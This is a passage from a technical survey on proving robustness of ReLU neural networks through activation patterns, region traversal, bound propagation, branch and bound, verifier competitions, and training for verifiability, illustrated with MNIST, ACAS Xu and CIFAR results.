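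Convex patterns found in this way often cover very few inputs. Gopinath and colleagues therefore also look for patterns within a single layer, ignoring the layers before it. Such a pattern corresponds to a union of convex regions, one for each possible pattern of the earlier neurons. To find candidates, they train a decision tree to predict the class from the states of that layer's neurons. Each path from the root to a leaf is a partial pattern. They discard paths that misclassify any example and pass the rest to the verifier, starting with those that cover the most examples. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they fix additional neurons that have the same state for every example that follows the pattern.

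They tested this on a network from ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid collisions. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. One pattern in the fifth layer, for the advice "clear of conflict", covered 109,417 of 384,221 inputs, and the verifier proved a strengthened version within five minutes. They also derived 3,600 convex patterns from 5,532 of these inputs, an average of about 1.5 inputs per pattern, and proved all of them at about a minute each.

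A layer pattern can also divide a proof into two easier ones. To prove that every input in a given box leads to "clear of conflict", one can prove that every input follows the pattern and that the pattern guarantees this advice. For one box, this reduced the proof time from 31 minutes to 7. But often no single pattern covers the whole box. For two other boxes, Gopinath and colleagues had to check many earlier-layer patterns and the remaining space separately.

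Sometimes even fixing the full pattern doesn't guarantee the class. With c = −1, the pentagon contains a class change, so the class isn't guaranteed no matter which neurons are fixed in their states at x₀. A simple remedy is to keep the full pattern fixed and also require the local formula for the margin to be positive, but then no neuron is free to switch.

*Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks* (Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora, 2020) also frees neurons in this case. Let m be the network's true margin and m̂ the local formula for it. The method searches for the smallest pattern that guarantees m > m̂ − ε, for a chosen ε > 0, instead of one that guarantees the class. The full pattern always meets this condition, because m = m̂ wherever it holds. The method then adds the inequality m̂ ≥ ε, which makes m positive.

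With c = −1, the local formula is m̂ = 4x₂ − 3. Letting z₁₁ and z₂₁ switch off can only raise the true score above this formula, because each then outputs 0 where the formula uses a negative number, and both enter the score with a positive sign. The example therefore needs no allowance ε. The class is guaranteed not to change wherever z₁₂ is on, z₁₃ and z₂₂ are off, and x₂ > 0.75. This set has an area of 4.78, compared with 4.22 for the full pattern with the same margin condition.

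In larger networks, a bigger ε frees more neurons but makes the margin condition stricter. Dingliwal and colleagues used a diabetes-prediction network with 22 hidden neurons, whose training data produced 127 different patterns. Starting from one input for each pattern, they compared their method with that of Gopinath and colleagues, setting ε to half the margin at the starting input. The sets from their method contained more training data in 50 cases, the same amount in 41, and less in the other 36. In 53 cases the older method couldn't free any neuron, because the full pattern did not guarantee the class.

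### Patterns shared by a whole class

The methods so far start from individual inputs or from decision trees. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) instead look for one pattern that most inputs of a class follow. They object that norm balls are too small to reach new data. In MNIST, even the two closest images of the same digit are much further apart in the ℓ∞ norm than 0.05, the largest radius used in the 2021 verification competition. Certified balls of this size around all the training images would therefore contain practically no test images.

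To find a class's pattern, they run its training images through the network and count how often each neuron is on. A neuron is fixed as on if it is on for at least a share δ of the images (here δ is a number, not a perturbation), and as off if it is off for at least that share. The others stay free. Lowering δ fixes more neurons, so fewer images follow the pattern. The table gives their counts for the 10,000 MNIST test images, summed over the ten digits.

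| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network, which had 256 neurons in each layer, classifies every input that follows the pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%). Marabou also confirmed that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once for δ = 0.99. For δ = 1, every pair of digits has some input that follows both patterns.

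Geng, Le and colleagues also combined patterns with norm balls. They took seven MNIST images, each with a known adversarial example nearby, and asked whether the class could change within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 if the perturbed image had to follow the pattern for δ = 0.99. Marabou ruled this out for six of the seven. On a CIFAR-10 network with 2,568 ReLUs, with radius 0.12 and δ = 0.9, it ruled out a change to just one rival class for each of three images out of seven.

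These results do not make the images more robust. The known adversarial examples still exist, but they don't follow the pattern, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The guarantee helps in practice only if the system checks every input against the pattern and treats those that violate it as unverified. This check would flag 16% of the test images of a 1.

### Removing neurons that are not needed

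Many of the neurons in a mined pattern are unnecessary. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for minimal patterns, from which no neuron can be freed without losing the guarantee. If a pattern guarantees the class, so does any pattern that fixes additional neurons. A neuron that can't be freed at one point in the search therefore can't be freed later, so trying each neuron once is enough to find a minimal pattern. The result depends on the order in which the neurons are tried, and another minimal pattern may fix fewer neurons.

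They compare three methods. Coarsen frees one neuron at a time and calls the verifier after each. StochCoarsen frees random groups of neurons, which takes far fewer calls. OptAdvPrune first attacks images of the class and keeps the neurons whose states in an attacked image contradict the pattern, because one of these must stay fixed to exclude that image. It calls the verifier only at the end, and adds more attacked images if the proof fails. For the MNIST digit 0, the results were:

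| Method | Fixed neurons | Verifier calls | Test images of a 0 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |

On a breast cancer dataset, with a much smaller network, Coarsen reduced one pattern from 102 neurons to 31 and raised its test coverage from 81% to 95%. The patterns may not be strictly minimal, because the researchers kept a neuron fixed whenever the verifier failed to finish within five minutes. The later and earlier works also report different test coverage, without explanation, for what should be the same starting pattern. For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, the later work reports 70% and the earlier one 84%.

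Geng, Wang and colleagues also estimate that the volume of the set for the digit 0 grew about 10⁸-fold. That is an increase in width of only 2.4% for each of the 784 pixels. The estimate is also rough, and the gain in test coverage is better evidence. They measure how far one image can move along each axis separately and treat these distances as the sides of a box, whose corners may lie outside the set.

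For VGG-19, which has 8,192 neurons in the layers they examined, no verifier could check the patterns. Instead, they used two attacks, each generating 100 adversarial examples per image. None of these examples followed the pattern of the original class. However, the attacks aimed only to change the prediction. An attacker who knew about the pattern could also try to satisfy it, and without a proof, we can't rule out that they would succeed. The patterns covered only about 40% of the training images of their class.

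### Do the patterns cover unrealistic inputs?

Geng, Le and colleagues suggest that the verified pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. But the pattern, though derived from images of a 1, applies to the whole input space. The first layer again has only 256 neurons for 784 inputs, so adding any vector from its null space to an image of a 1 leaves the pattern unchanged, however strange the result looks. Behrmann and colleagues' altered images are an example, since any pattern that includes their 3 also includes the 6 and the 4. Proving that a network gives all these inputs the same label shows that it is consistent but doesn't show that the label is right.

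One reply is to also require inputs to lie in a norm ball around a real image, as in the experiments with radius 0.3. Every covered input is then close to that image, but the guarantee no longer extends to new images far from it, and covering such images was the reason for using patterns.

Another reply is to describe realistic inputs with a generative model, a network trained to produce or recognise them. *VeriFlow* (2024) restricts verification to inputs that are typical under such a model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generative models to represent realistic changes, and notes that the guarantee is only as reliable as the model. A failed proof yields a counterexample, which a person can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generative model is at fault.

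The objection refutes the claim to have defined a digit, but the guarantee still holds, because a statement about all inputs that follow a pattern also covers the realistic ones. Unrealistic inputs do make the proof harder. If the network assigns even one of them the wrong class, the pattern has to fix more neurons, and it may then exclude real images for no practical benefit.

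## Verification across many activation regions

Fixing even part of the activation pattern limits which inputs the guarantee covers. A verifier can instead let every neuron switch and check the class under each pattern that occurs. It can start in the input's own region and cross one facet at a time into neighbouring regions. Most current verifiers start with a whole norm ball and fix neurons only when necessary.

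### Crossing the nearest facet first

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis) extends the single-region bound to as many regions as necessary. Its algorithm, GeoCert, keeps a queue of facets ordered by distance from the input. If the decision boundary passes through a region, GeoCert treats the boundary as one of that region's facets.

1. Put all facets of the input's own region in the queue.
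2. Remove the nearest facet from the queue.
3. If this facet lies on the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the robust radius.
4. Otherwise, enter the region on the other side, add its facets to the queue unless the search has already visited it, and return to step 2.

Finding the distance to a facet requires solving a linear program for the ℓ∞ norm or a quadratic program for the ℓ₂ norm. The neuron distance formula is not enough because the nearest point on the hyperplane may lie outside the facet.

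To see why the result is exact, consider the straight line from the input to the nearest class change, at distance ρ. The line crosses each facet at a distance of at most ρ, so the queue contains a facet no further away than ρ until the search reaches the class change. Every distance that GeoCert removes from the queue is therefore a lower bound on the robust radius, so we can stop at any time and keep the largest distance removed so far.

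For x₀ with c = 1 and the ℓ₂ norm, the search crosses these facets:

| Distance | Facet | Changes from the pattern at x₀ | Score beyond the facet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | lower edge of the pentagon | z₂₁ off | 1 |
| 0.71 | lower left edge of the pentagon | z₁₁ off | 2x₂ − 2x₁ + 1, at least 1 |
| 0.71 | x₁ + x₂ = 1, below the pentagon | z₁₁ and z₂₁ off | 1 |
| 1 | right edge of the pentagon | z₂₂ on | 4x₂ − 2x₁ + 3 |
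| 1.12 | x₁ = 2, below the pentagon | z₂₁ off, z₂₂ on | 5 − 2x₁ |
| 1.41 | upper left edge of the pentagon | z₁₂ off | 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 3, at least 5 |

The table omits facets between two regions that the search has already visited. The next smallest distance in the queue is √2.5 ≈ 1.58, the distance to the decision boundary at (2.5, 0.5). Two ordinary facets are equally far away, but crossing them first would not change the answer. After visiting seven regions, GeoCert returns √2.5, the true radius. With c = −1, the decision boundary is only 0.25 from x₀, closer than any edge of the pentagon, so the search stops immediately.

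GeoCert can skip some regions if it has a Lipschitz constant L for the margin m. It orders facets by the smallest value of ‖y − x₀‖ + m(y)/L over points y on the facet, because a line from x₀ through y can't reach a class change at a shorter distance. With L = √105 in the example, the upper left edge gets a value of about 2.04, which is more than 1.58, so the search never crosses that edge.

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on two small networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. They compared it with a mixed-integer solver, which also gives the exact radius, and with Fast-Lip, a fast lower bound based on Lipschitz constants. The figures are averages over 1,000 images.

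| Hidden neurons | Norm | Exact radius | Fast-Lip bound | GeoCert time | Mixed-integer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | ℓ∞ | 0.175 | 0.092 | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 70 | ℓ₂ | 1.414 | 0.905 | 2.8 s | 2.0 s |
| 40 | ℓ∞ | 0.190 | 0.116 | 4.9 s | 0.8 s |
| 40 | ℓ₂ | 1.533 | 1.124 | 7.0 s | 4.5 s |

GeoCert was slower in every case, but it gives useful bounds before it finishes. On a network with 60 hidden neurons, neither exact method finished within five minutes. By then, GeoCert had proved larger radii than the other two methods for the five images that Jordan and colleagues list. The comparison favours GeoCert somewhat, because the mixed-integer solver tried only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

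### Visiting every region in a set

When a question is about a whole set of inputs rather than the nearest class change, the search must reach every region that overlaps the set, but the order in which it visits them matters less.

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) lists the regions much as Gaines and Bi did. It starts from one input, finds the facets of that input's region with linear programs, and repeats this in each neighbouring region. Crossing a facet usually switches one neuron on or off. But two neurons in different layers may share a hyperplane, for instance if the later one has no bias and receives only the earlier one's output. RPM therefore checks every neuron whose inequality coincides with the facet.

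In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) search a closed convex set layer by layer. They find the regions that the first layer creates, then divide each one by the hyperplanes of the second layer, and so on. Before each stage, they use linear programs to find the hyperplanes that cross the set, and ignore the rest. They prove that the search reaches every region that overlaps the set. If k hyperplanes cross the set, there may be up to 2ᵏ patterns to check.

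Both methods can stop as soon as they find a violation. Vincent and Schwager tested this on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs. The property required that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The table gives the times in seconds. The face lattice method computes the exact result layer by layer and cannot detect a violation until it finishes.

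| Network | Property | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,7 | violated | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| 1,8 | violated | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| 3,8 | holds | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| 5,6 | holds | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

The times are very short partly because these violations are easy to find. Xu and colleagues found every violation of the same property in the first region they visited. For another property, they needed to search up to 10,000 regions to find most of the violations.

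The number of regions limits both methods. Vincent and Schwager needed 44 hours to list the 93,298 regions of a network that models an aircraft steering along a runway, although it has only two inputs. Their rule of thumb is that a network with N neurons and n inputs has about Nⁿ activation patterns. With hundreds of inputs, this exceeds 2ᴺ, the number of ways to set each neuron on or off, so the input dimension no longer limits the count. Xu and colleagues applied their traversal to an MNIST network with 60 hidden neurons, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.05. For some images they visited more than 10,000 regions before finding a class change, while for many others they found one in the image's own region.

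### Starting from a ball

A verifier that starts from the whole ball does not list the activation regions. It first computes lower and upper bounds, l and u, on every pre-activation over the ball. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is stable, so its ReLU is linear throughout the ball. For each unstable neuron, the verifier replaces the ReLU with linear bounds. If the resulting lower bound on the margin is positive, the class can't change in the ball.

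Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to get the bounds. For c = 1 and the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around x₀, both inputs range from 0 to 2. Then z₁₁ lies between −1 and 3, z₁₂ between 0 and 4, and z₁₃ between −3 and −1, so only the first of these neurons is unstable. In the second layer, z₂₂ = h₁₁ + h₁₂ − h₁₃ − 5 is at most 3 + 4 − 0 − 5 = 2, so the score is at least 2·0 − 2 + 1 = −1, which is too low to prove anything. The bound is loose because h₁₁ is largest at (2, 2) and h₁₂ at (2, 0), so no input maximizes both.

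Linear bounds keep track of the inputs. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation z and output h, the best possible ones are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The relaxation's linear constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between l and u. Its area is |l|u/2, so the relaxation error vanishes as either bound approaches 0 and the neuron becomes stable.

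In the example, l = −1 and u = 3 give h₁₁ ≤ 0.75(z₁₁ + 1) = 0.75(x₁ + x₂). Substituting this into the second layer gives

z₂₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 2) − 5 = 1.75x₁ − 0.25x₂ − 3.

On the ball, the right-hand side is at most 0.5, so the score is at least 0.5. This certifies a radius of 1, twice the radius from the single-region certificate.

Linear bound propagation performs these substitutions for the whole network, from the margin back to the input. This produces a single linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball, and Hölder's inequality gives its minimum over the ball without a linear program. The calculation consists mainly of matrix products, so it runs well on a GPU. The verifier may use h ≥ αz as the lower bound on an unstable neuron, with any α between 0 and 1. The method α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to increase the final bound.

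### Splitting on unstable neurons

At a radius of 1.25, linear bounds are no longer enough to verify the example. Neurons z₁₁, z₁₂, z₂₁ and z₂₂ are now unstable. The upper bound on z₂₂ rises to 1.25, so the lower bound on the score falls to −0.25.

Branch and bound handles this by splitting the problem on an unstable neuron and bounding each part separately. Splitting on z₁₁ gives two cases:

- If the neuron is on, h₁₁ equals z₁₁ exactly. The upper bound on z₂₂ falls to 0.75, and the score is at least 0.25.
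- If the neuron is off, h₁₁ is zero. Then z₂₂ is at most −0.5, so its neuron is off too, and the score is at least 1.

Both bounds are positive, so the certificate holds. The true ℓ∞ radius is 1.5.

| Method | Lower bound on the score, radius 1 | Radius 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 | −2 |
| Linear bounds | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Linear bounds, one split on z₁₁ | 1 | 0.25 |
| Exact minimum | 1 | 0.5 |

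The larger ball overlaps seven activation regions, but two subproblems were enough. If a bound is still negative, the verifier splits that subproblem again. Once it has fixed every unstable neuron, the network is affine and the subproblem is the single-pattern linear program that Bastani and colleagues used, restricted to the ball. This program has no relaxation error, so the method always finishes if we ignore rounding.

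When a network has few inputs, splitting the input set can work better than splitting on neurons, but it may never finish if the bounds are too crude. For example, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, consider a network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 as x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁). With interval arithmetic, no finite division of the input square gives the exact maximum.

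A mixed-integer program expresses the same problem in one system. For each unstable neuron it adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, with the conditions

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the constraints force h = z, and if δ = 0, they force h = 0. Gokavarapu proves that this encoding is exact whenever the bounds l and u are valid, and shows that allowing δ to take any value between 0 and 1 gives exactly the triangle above. Tight bounds therefore determine in advance whether more neurons are active or inactive, and shrink the triangles of the others. General-purpose solvers handle mixed-integer programs with their own form of branch and bound, which can work well on small networks.

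### Why unstable neurons govern the cost

All three approaches depend on k, the number of unstable neurons. A traversal may cross the hyperplanes of these k neurons inside a ball, a mixed-integer program has k binary variables, and branch and bound may need up to 2ᵏ subproblems. Stable neurons contribute no relaxation error. Some training methods are therefore designed to reduce the number of unstable neurons.

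Exact verification is NP-hard, so we can't expect any method to avoid this growth on every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that illustrate why. Each problem encodes a logic formula in a network with one hidden layer, and the verifier has to determine whether some input satisfies the formula.

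In this encoding, the condition "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes the neuron max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which is 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true, provided that all inputs are 0 or 1. To force each variable x between 0 and 1 to take one of these two values, we add the term max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero only at 0 and 1. The formula then has a solution exactly when the sum of all these terms is zero for some input. A fast exact verifier could check this and would therefore solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

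Another set of problems in the competition shows the effect of unstable neurons more directly. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen created it by rewriting existing networks so that stable neurons become unstable. The function each network computes and the property to prove stay the same, but the property becomes harder to verify.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) compares verifiers' timeout rates across several features of the problem. The share of unstable neurons made little difference to the timeout rate when the margin depended on only a few inputs.

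### Relaxing several neurons together

The triangle relaxation bounds each neuron separately, so it ignores dependencies between neurons. For example, the function x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) again computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. Its maximum is 1, but the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5. A multi-neuron relaxation, which bounds several neurons of a layer together, gives the exact maximum.

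Mao and colleagues prove that relaxing more neurons together cannot always replace splitting. In their example, a network with two inputs first produces pairs (u₁, u₂) that fill a triangle with two thin spikes, one ending at (2, 0) and the other at (0, 2). The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair the network can produce. A convex relaxation must also include the midpoint of the two ends, (1, 1), where the function is zero. Its lower bound is therefore 0 or less, however many neurons of a layer it considers together.

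Scaling the weights can make this error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem, because for any fixed share of the layers below 100%, the relaxation still fails on some network.

The result concerns all networks, so it doesn't rule out good bounds on a particular one. Mao and colleagues also show that every ReLU network has an equivalent version for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. This version copies the inputs through all layers, so that no layer loses the connection to them. But computing the relaxation may be intractable. Multi-neuron relaxations have a more practical use in branch and bound, where they need at most as many subproblems as there are activation patterns to get exact bounds. Single-neuron relaxations can need at least that many.

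### Finding the inputs that satisfy a property

A verifier that can't certify a whole ball can often still certify part of it. The preimage of an output property is the set of all inputs whose outputs have the property. Vincent and Schwager compute it exactly. In a region where the output is Tx + t, the property Ay ≤ b becomes A(Tx + t) ≤ b, a system of linear inequalities in x. The solutions within each region form a polyhedron, and the preimage is the union of these polyhedra.

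If the search stops early, the polyhedra found so far form an under-approximation of the preimage. Every input in it has the property, but some inputs with the property are missing. The search can also skip regions safely if the network is one-to-one and has a continuous inverse. The preimage of a connected set is then connected, so the search only has to continue from regions that contain part of the preimage. For ten steps of a learned oscillator model, this reduced the number of regions from 33,946 to 2,735 and the time from 16 minutes to one minute.

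Linear bounds give an under-approximation without listing regions. At radius 1.25 in the example, −5 is a valid lower bound on z₂₂, and the upper bound is 1.25. The triangle then gives h₂₂ ≤ 0.2(z₂₂ + 5), and substitution gives

score ≥ 0.48 − 0.32x₁ + 0.04x₂.

The right-hand side is negative in a strip along the right edge of the ball, which is why the certificate failed. But it is positive wherever 8x₁ − x₂ < 12, which covers 75% of the ball's area. Splitting on z₁₁ then certifies the rest.

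### Current verifiers

The yearly verification competition gives the broadest comparison. In 2025, eight teams took part, and the main track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in total. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The table shows the four best tools and a simple baseline.

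| Tool | Problems decided | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Incorrect or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (baseline) | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. It includes the conditions from earlier splits in the propagation, so each split tightens all later bounds. Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

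SuperSimple runs an attack and then computes linear bounds, but never splits the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Splitting therefore matters much more for proving robustness than for finding counterexamples.

The winner decided 94% of the problems, but that share depends on which problems people submit. One new set uses image classifiers Konstantin Kaulen had trained for certified robustness. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 remained undecided. The worst network had 14% of its properties undecided. Its certified accuracy was 60.3% and its ordinary accuracy was 85.4%, so the undecided cases could account for more than half of the difference.

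### Checking the verifiers

A verifier is a program and may contain errors. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. In 2026 the competition's organisers ran this check with one fixed software version and no longer accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the input limits. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, because most problems have no known answer.

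Troxell and colleagues address this with 225 problems that are robust by construction. In one type, neurons come in pairs with the pre-activations w·x + b₁ and −w·x + b₂. These add up to b₁ + b₂, which is positive, so at least one neuron in each pair is always on, and this guarantees the class. But each neuron is unstable by itself, and a relaxation that treats the two separately misses the connection between them. PyRAT solved all 14 problems of this type and α,β-CROWN solved 13, but NeuralSAT solved only six and Marabou two. Over all types, α,β-CROWN solved the most problems, 193 of 225, though some of the other tools could not process every architecture.

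Several verifiers also reported counterexamples that do not exist, for example when the ball's radius was 99.9% of the exact robust radius. Numerical tolerances explain many of these errors. In a separate test on networks that were not robust, Troxell and colleagues found that a bug led one popular verifier to certify some of them as robust, which is a more dangerous error. The developers have since fixed the bug.

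A verifier could avoid the need for trust by producing a proof that a much simpler program can check. Gokavarapu builds such proofs from Farkas certificates. A Farkas certificate is a list of non-negative multipliers that combine a system of linear inequalities into an obvious contradiction. Suppose that, with c = 1, some admissible perturbation of x₀ lowered the score to zero or less. Then

4δ₂ ≤ −3 and −δ₂ ≤ 1/2.

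Adding four times the second inequality to the first gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible. The multipliers 1 and 4 therefore prove that the class can't change anywhere in the pentagon.

Every linear system without a solution has such a certificate, and with d variables it needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The checker uses exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the result. A proof for branch and bound needs one certificate for each final subproblem, evidence for the bounds l and u, and a check that the splits cover all cases, so it can become very long. The competition doesn't yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Such a proof would apply to the network in exact arithmetic, but computers round when they run the network.

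## Training networks to have larger admissible sets

A given network is hard to verify when many of its neurons are unstable near the input. Training can make verification easier by moving the neurons' hyperplanes away from the data, which also enlarges the admissible sets.

The simplest way to move a hyperplane is to change the neuron's bias. In the example, raising the bias of z₂₁ from 2 to 2.5 moves the lower edge of the pentagon from δ₂ = −0.5 to δ₂ = −0.75. But the radius of the largest disc around x₀ grows only from 0.5 to 0.71, because the hyperplane of z₁₁ is now the nearest. A training method therefore has to move many hyperplanes at once, for every training input, without making the predictions worse.

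### The maximum-margin regulariser

Croce and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for inputs that lie too close to a facet or to the decision boundary. For a training input x, the penalty is

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D),

where d_B is the distance to the nearest facet and d_D the distance to the decision boundary of the local affine function. They compute d_D for the correct class instead of the predicted one, so it is negative for a misclassified input, which always incurs a penalty. The constants γ_B and γ_D are target distances. Each term falls to zero as its distance reaches the target, so there is no reward for pushing a hyperplane any further. With c = 1 and both targets set to 1, the penalty for x₀ is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

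In practice, they average the first term over the k nearest hyperplanes and the second over several rival classes. They reduce k during training, until only the closest hyperplanes count. The three hyperplanes nearest x₀ are at distances 0.5, 0.71 and 1, so their terms are 0.5, 0.29 and 0, and a single training step moves both z₂₁ and z₁₁.

The table shows their results for convolutional networks and ℓ∞ perturbations. The first number in each cell is the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly. The second is the percentage of the first 1,000 test images for which a verifier also proved robustness at the stated radius. Wong and Kolter's method is a form of certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball.

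| Dataset and radius | Ordinary | Adversarial | Wong and Kolter | Regulariser | Regulariser and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.1 / 0 | 99.2 / 0 | 98.7 / 95.6 | 98.4 / 94.0 | 98.8 / 96.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 90.5 / 0 | 88.5 / 27.0 | 78.3 / 67.6 | 85.5 / 66.4 | 85.5 / 69.3 |
| German traffic signs, 4/255 | 92.9 / 0.5 | 93.2 / 19.0 | 84.4 / 63.4 | 86.7 / 50.4 | 85.1 / 61.6 |
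| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 75.4 / 0 | 73.0 / 11.5 | 61.1 / 52.0 | 65.4 / 39.0 | 64.6 / 45.8 |

On MNIST, the regulariser with adversarial training reduced accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy by nearly 11 points, and the verifiers still certified fewer than half of the images.

These certificates come from Wong and Kolter's verifier and a mixed-integer solver, and both work better when fewer neurons are unstable. With a limit of two minutes per image, the mixed-integer solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images for an ordinarily trained MNIST network, so it must have run out of time on nearly all of them. For networks trained with the regulariser, it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images.

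Croce and colleagues also trained networks with only the decision-boundary term for comparison. Adding the facet term multiplied the average certified ℓ₂ radius by 1.4 to 5.3 across six fully connected networks. Attacks then needed larger perturbations on some of these networks and smaller ones on others. Pushing facets away therefore seems to help more with proving robustness than with resisting attacks.

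### Locally linear training

Lee and colleagues enlarge regions for a different purpose. People often use a network's gradient to explain its predictions, and such an explanation is unreliable if the gradient changes after a tiny step. Their first version of the training objective rewards the ℓ₂ distance to the nearest facet directly:

loss − λ minᵢ |zᵢ| / ‖aᵢ‖.

This is hard to optimise, because the ratio changes abruptly when the gradient aᵢ is small and only the nearest neuron counts. However, multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by the same positive number doesn't move its hyperplane. They can therefore fix the scale by requiring |zᵢ| ≥ 1, after which a shorter gradient guarantees a larger distance. Turning this requirement into a penalty gives the relaxed objective

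loss + λ maxᵢ [‖aᵢ‖² + C max(0, 1 − |zᵢ|)].

Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, use the same construction to keep a single hyperplane away from the data. The last step replaces the maximum with an average over a chosen percentage of neurons, those with the largest bracketed terms.

The bracketed terms don't rank neurons exactly by distance. At x₀ they are 2, 2, 1, 4 and 4, so z₂₂ counts as much as z₂₁ even though z₂₂'s hyperplane is twice as far away. For their MNIST networks, Lee and colleagues averaged over all the neurons, so they didn't have to sort them and could use the estimate from a sample of inputs. The table compares two of these networks with the ordinarily trained one.

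| Training | Accuracy | Median ℓ₁ radius | Median ℓ₂ radius | Distinct patterns among 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0053 | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| Locally linear, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0530 | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| Locally linear, C = 1 | 97% | 0.1593 | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

The median ℓ₂ radius grew 15-fold with no visible loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold when accuracy fell by one percentage point. The median radius is still only a tenth of the radius of 0.3 at which Croce and colleagues tested robustness on MNIST.

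For the recurrent network that identifies speakers, the median radius rose from 0.00006 to 0.0002 at the same accuracy, and to 0.0012 when accuracy was one point lower. Lee and colleagues used the test data to choose the settings for this experiment, so these results may be too favourable. On Caltech-256, a dataset of photographs in 256 classes, they compared gradients at nearby inputs instead of measuring regions. The median of the largest gradient change they found was 6% smaller than after ordinary training, and accuracy was almost the same.

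### Training for stable neurons

Another approach directly reduces the number of unstable neurons. Xiao and colleagues (2019) compute lower and upper bounds on each pre-activation over a ball and train the network to put both bounds on the same side of zero. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) avoid computing bounds. For each training input x, they search the ball for an input x′ at which the neurons behave as differently as possible from how they behave at x, and then train the network to reduce this difference.

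The number of neurons that switch has no useful gradient, so Liu and colleagues measure the cosine of the angle between a layer's pre-activations at x and at x′, and give more weight to layers with fewer neurons. The cosine can stay close to 1 even when a neuron switches. If a layer's pre-activations change from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1), one of the two neurons switches off, but the cosine is still 0.9998.

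They trained MNIST networks for a radius of 0.3 and checked them with α,β-CROWN, allowing two minutes per image. The table gives results for the largest network, with 1.9 million parameters. Each cell shows the percentage of images proved robust, followed by the average percentage of stable neurons. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Training | Accuracy | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 |
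|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99.3% | 87.8 / 69.3 | 0.2 / 10.0 | 0 / 0 |
| TRADES | 99.1% | 94.5 / 78.4 | 2.3 / 17.2 | 0 / 0.1 |
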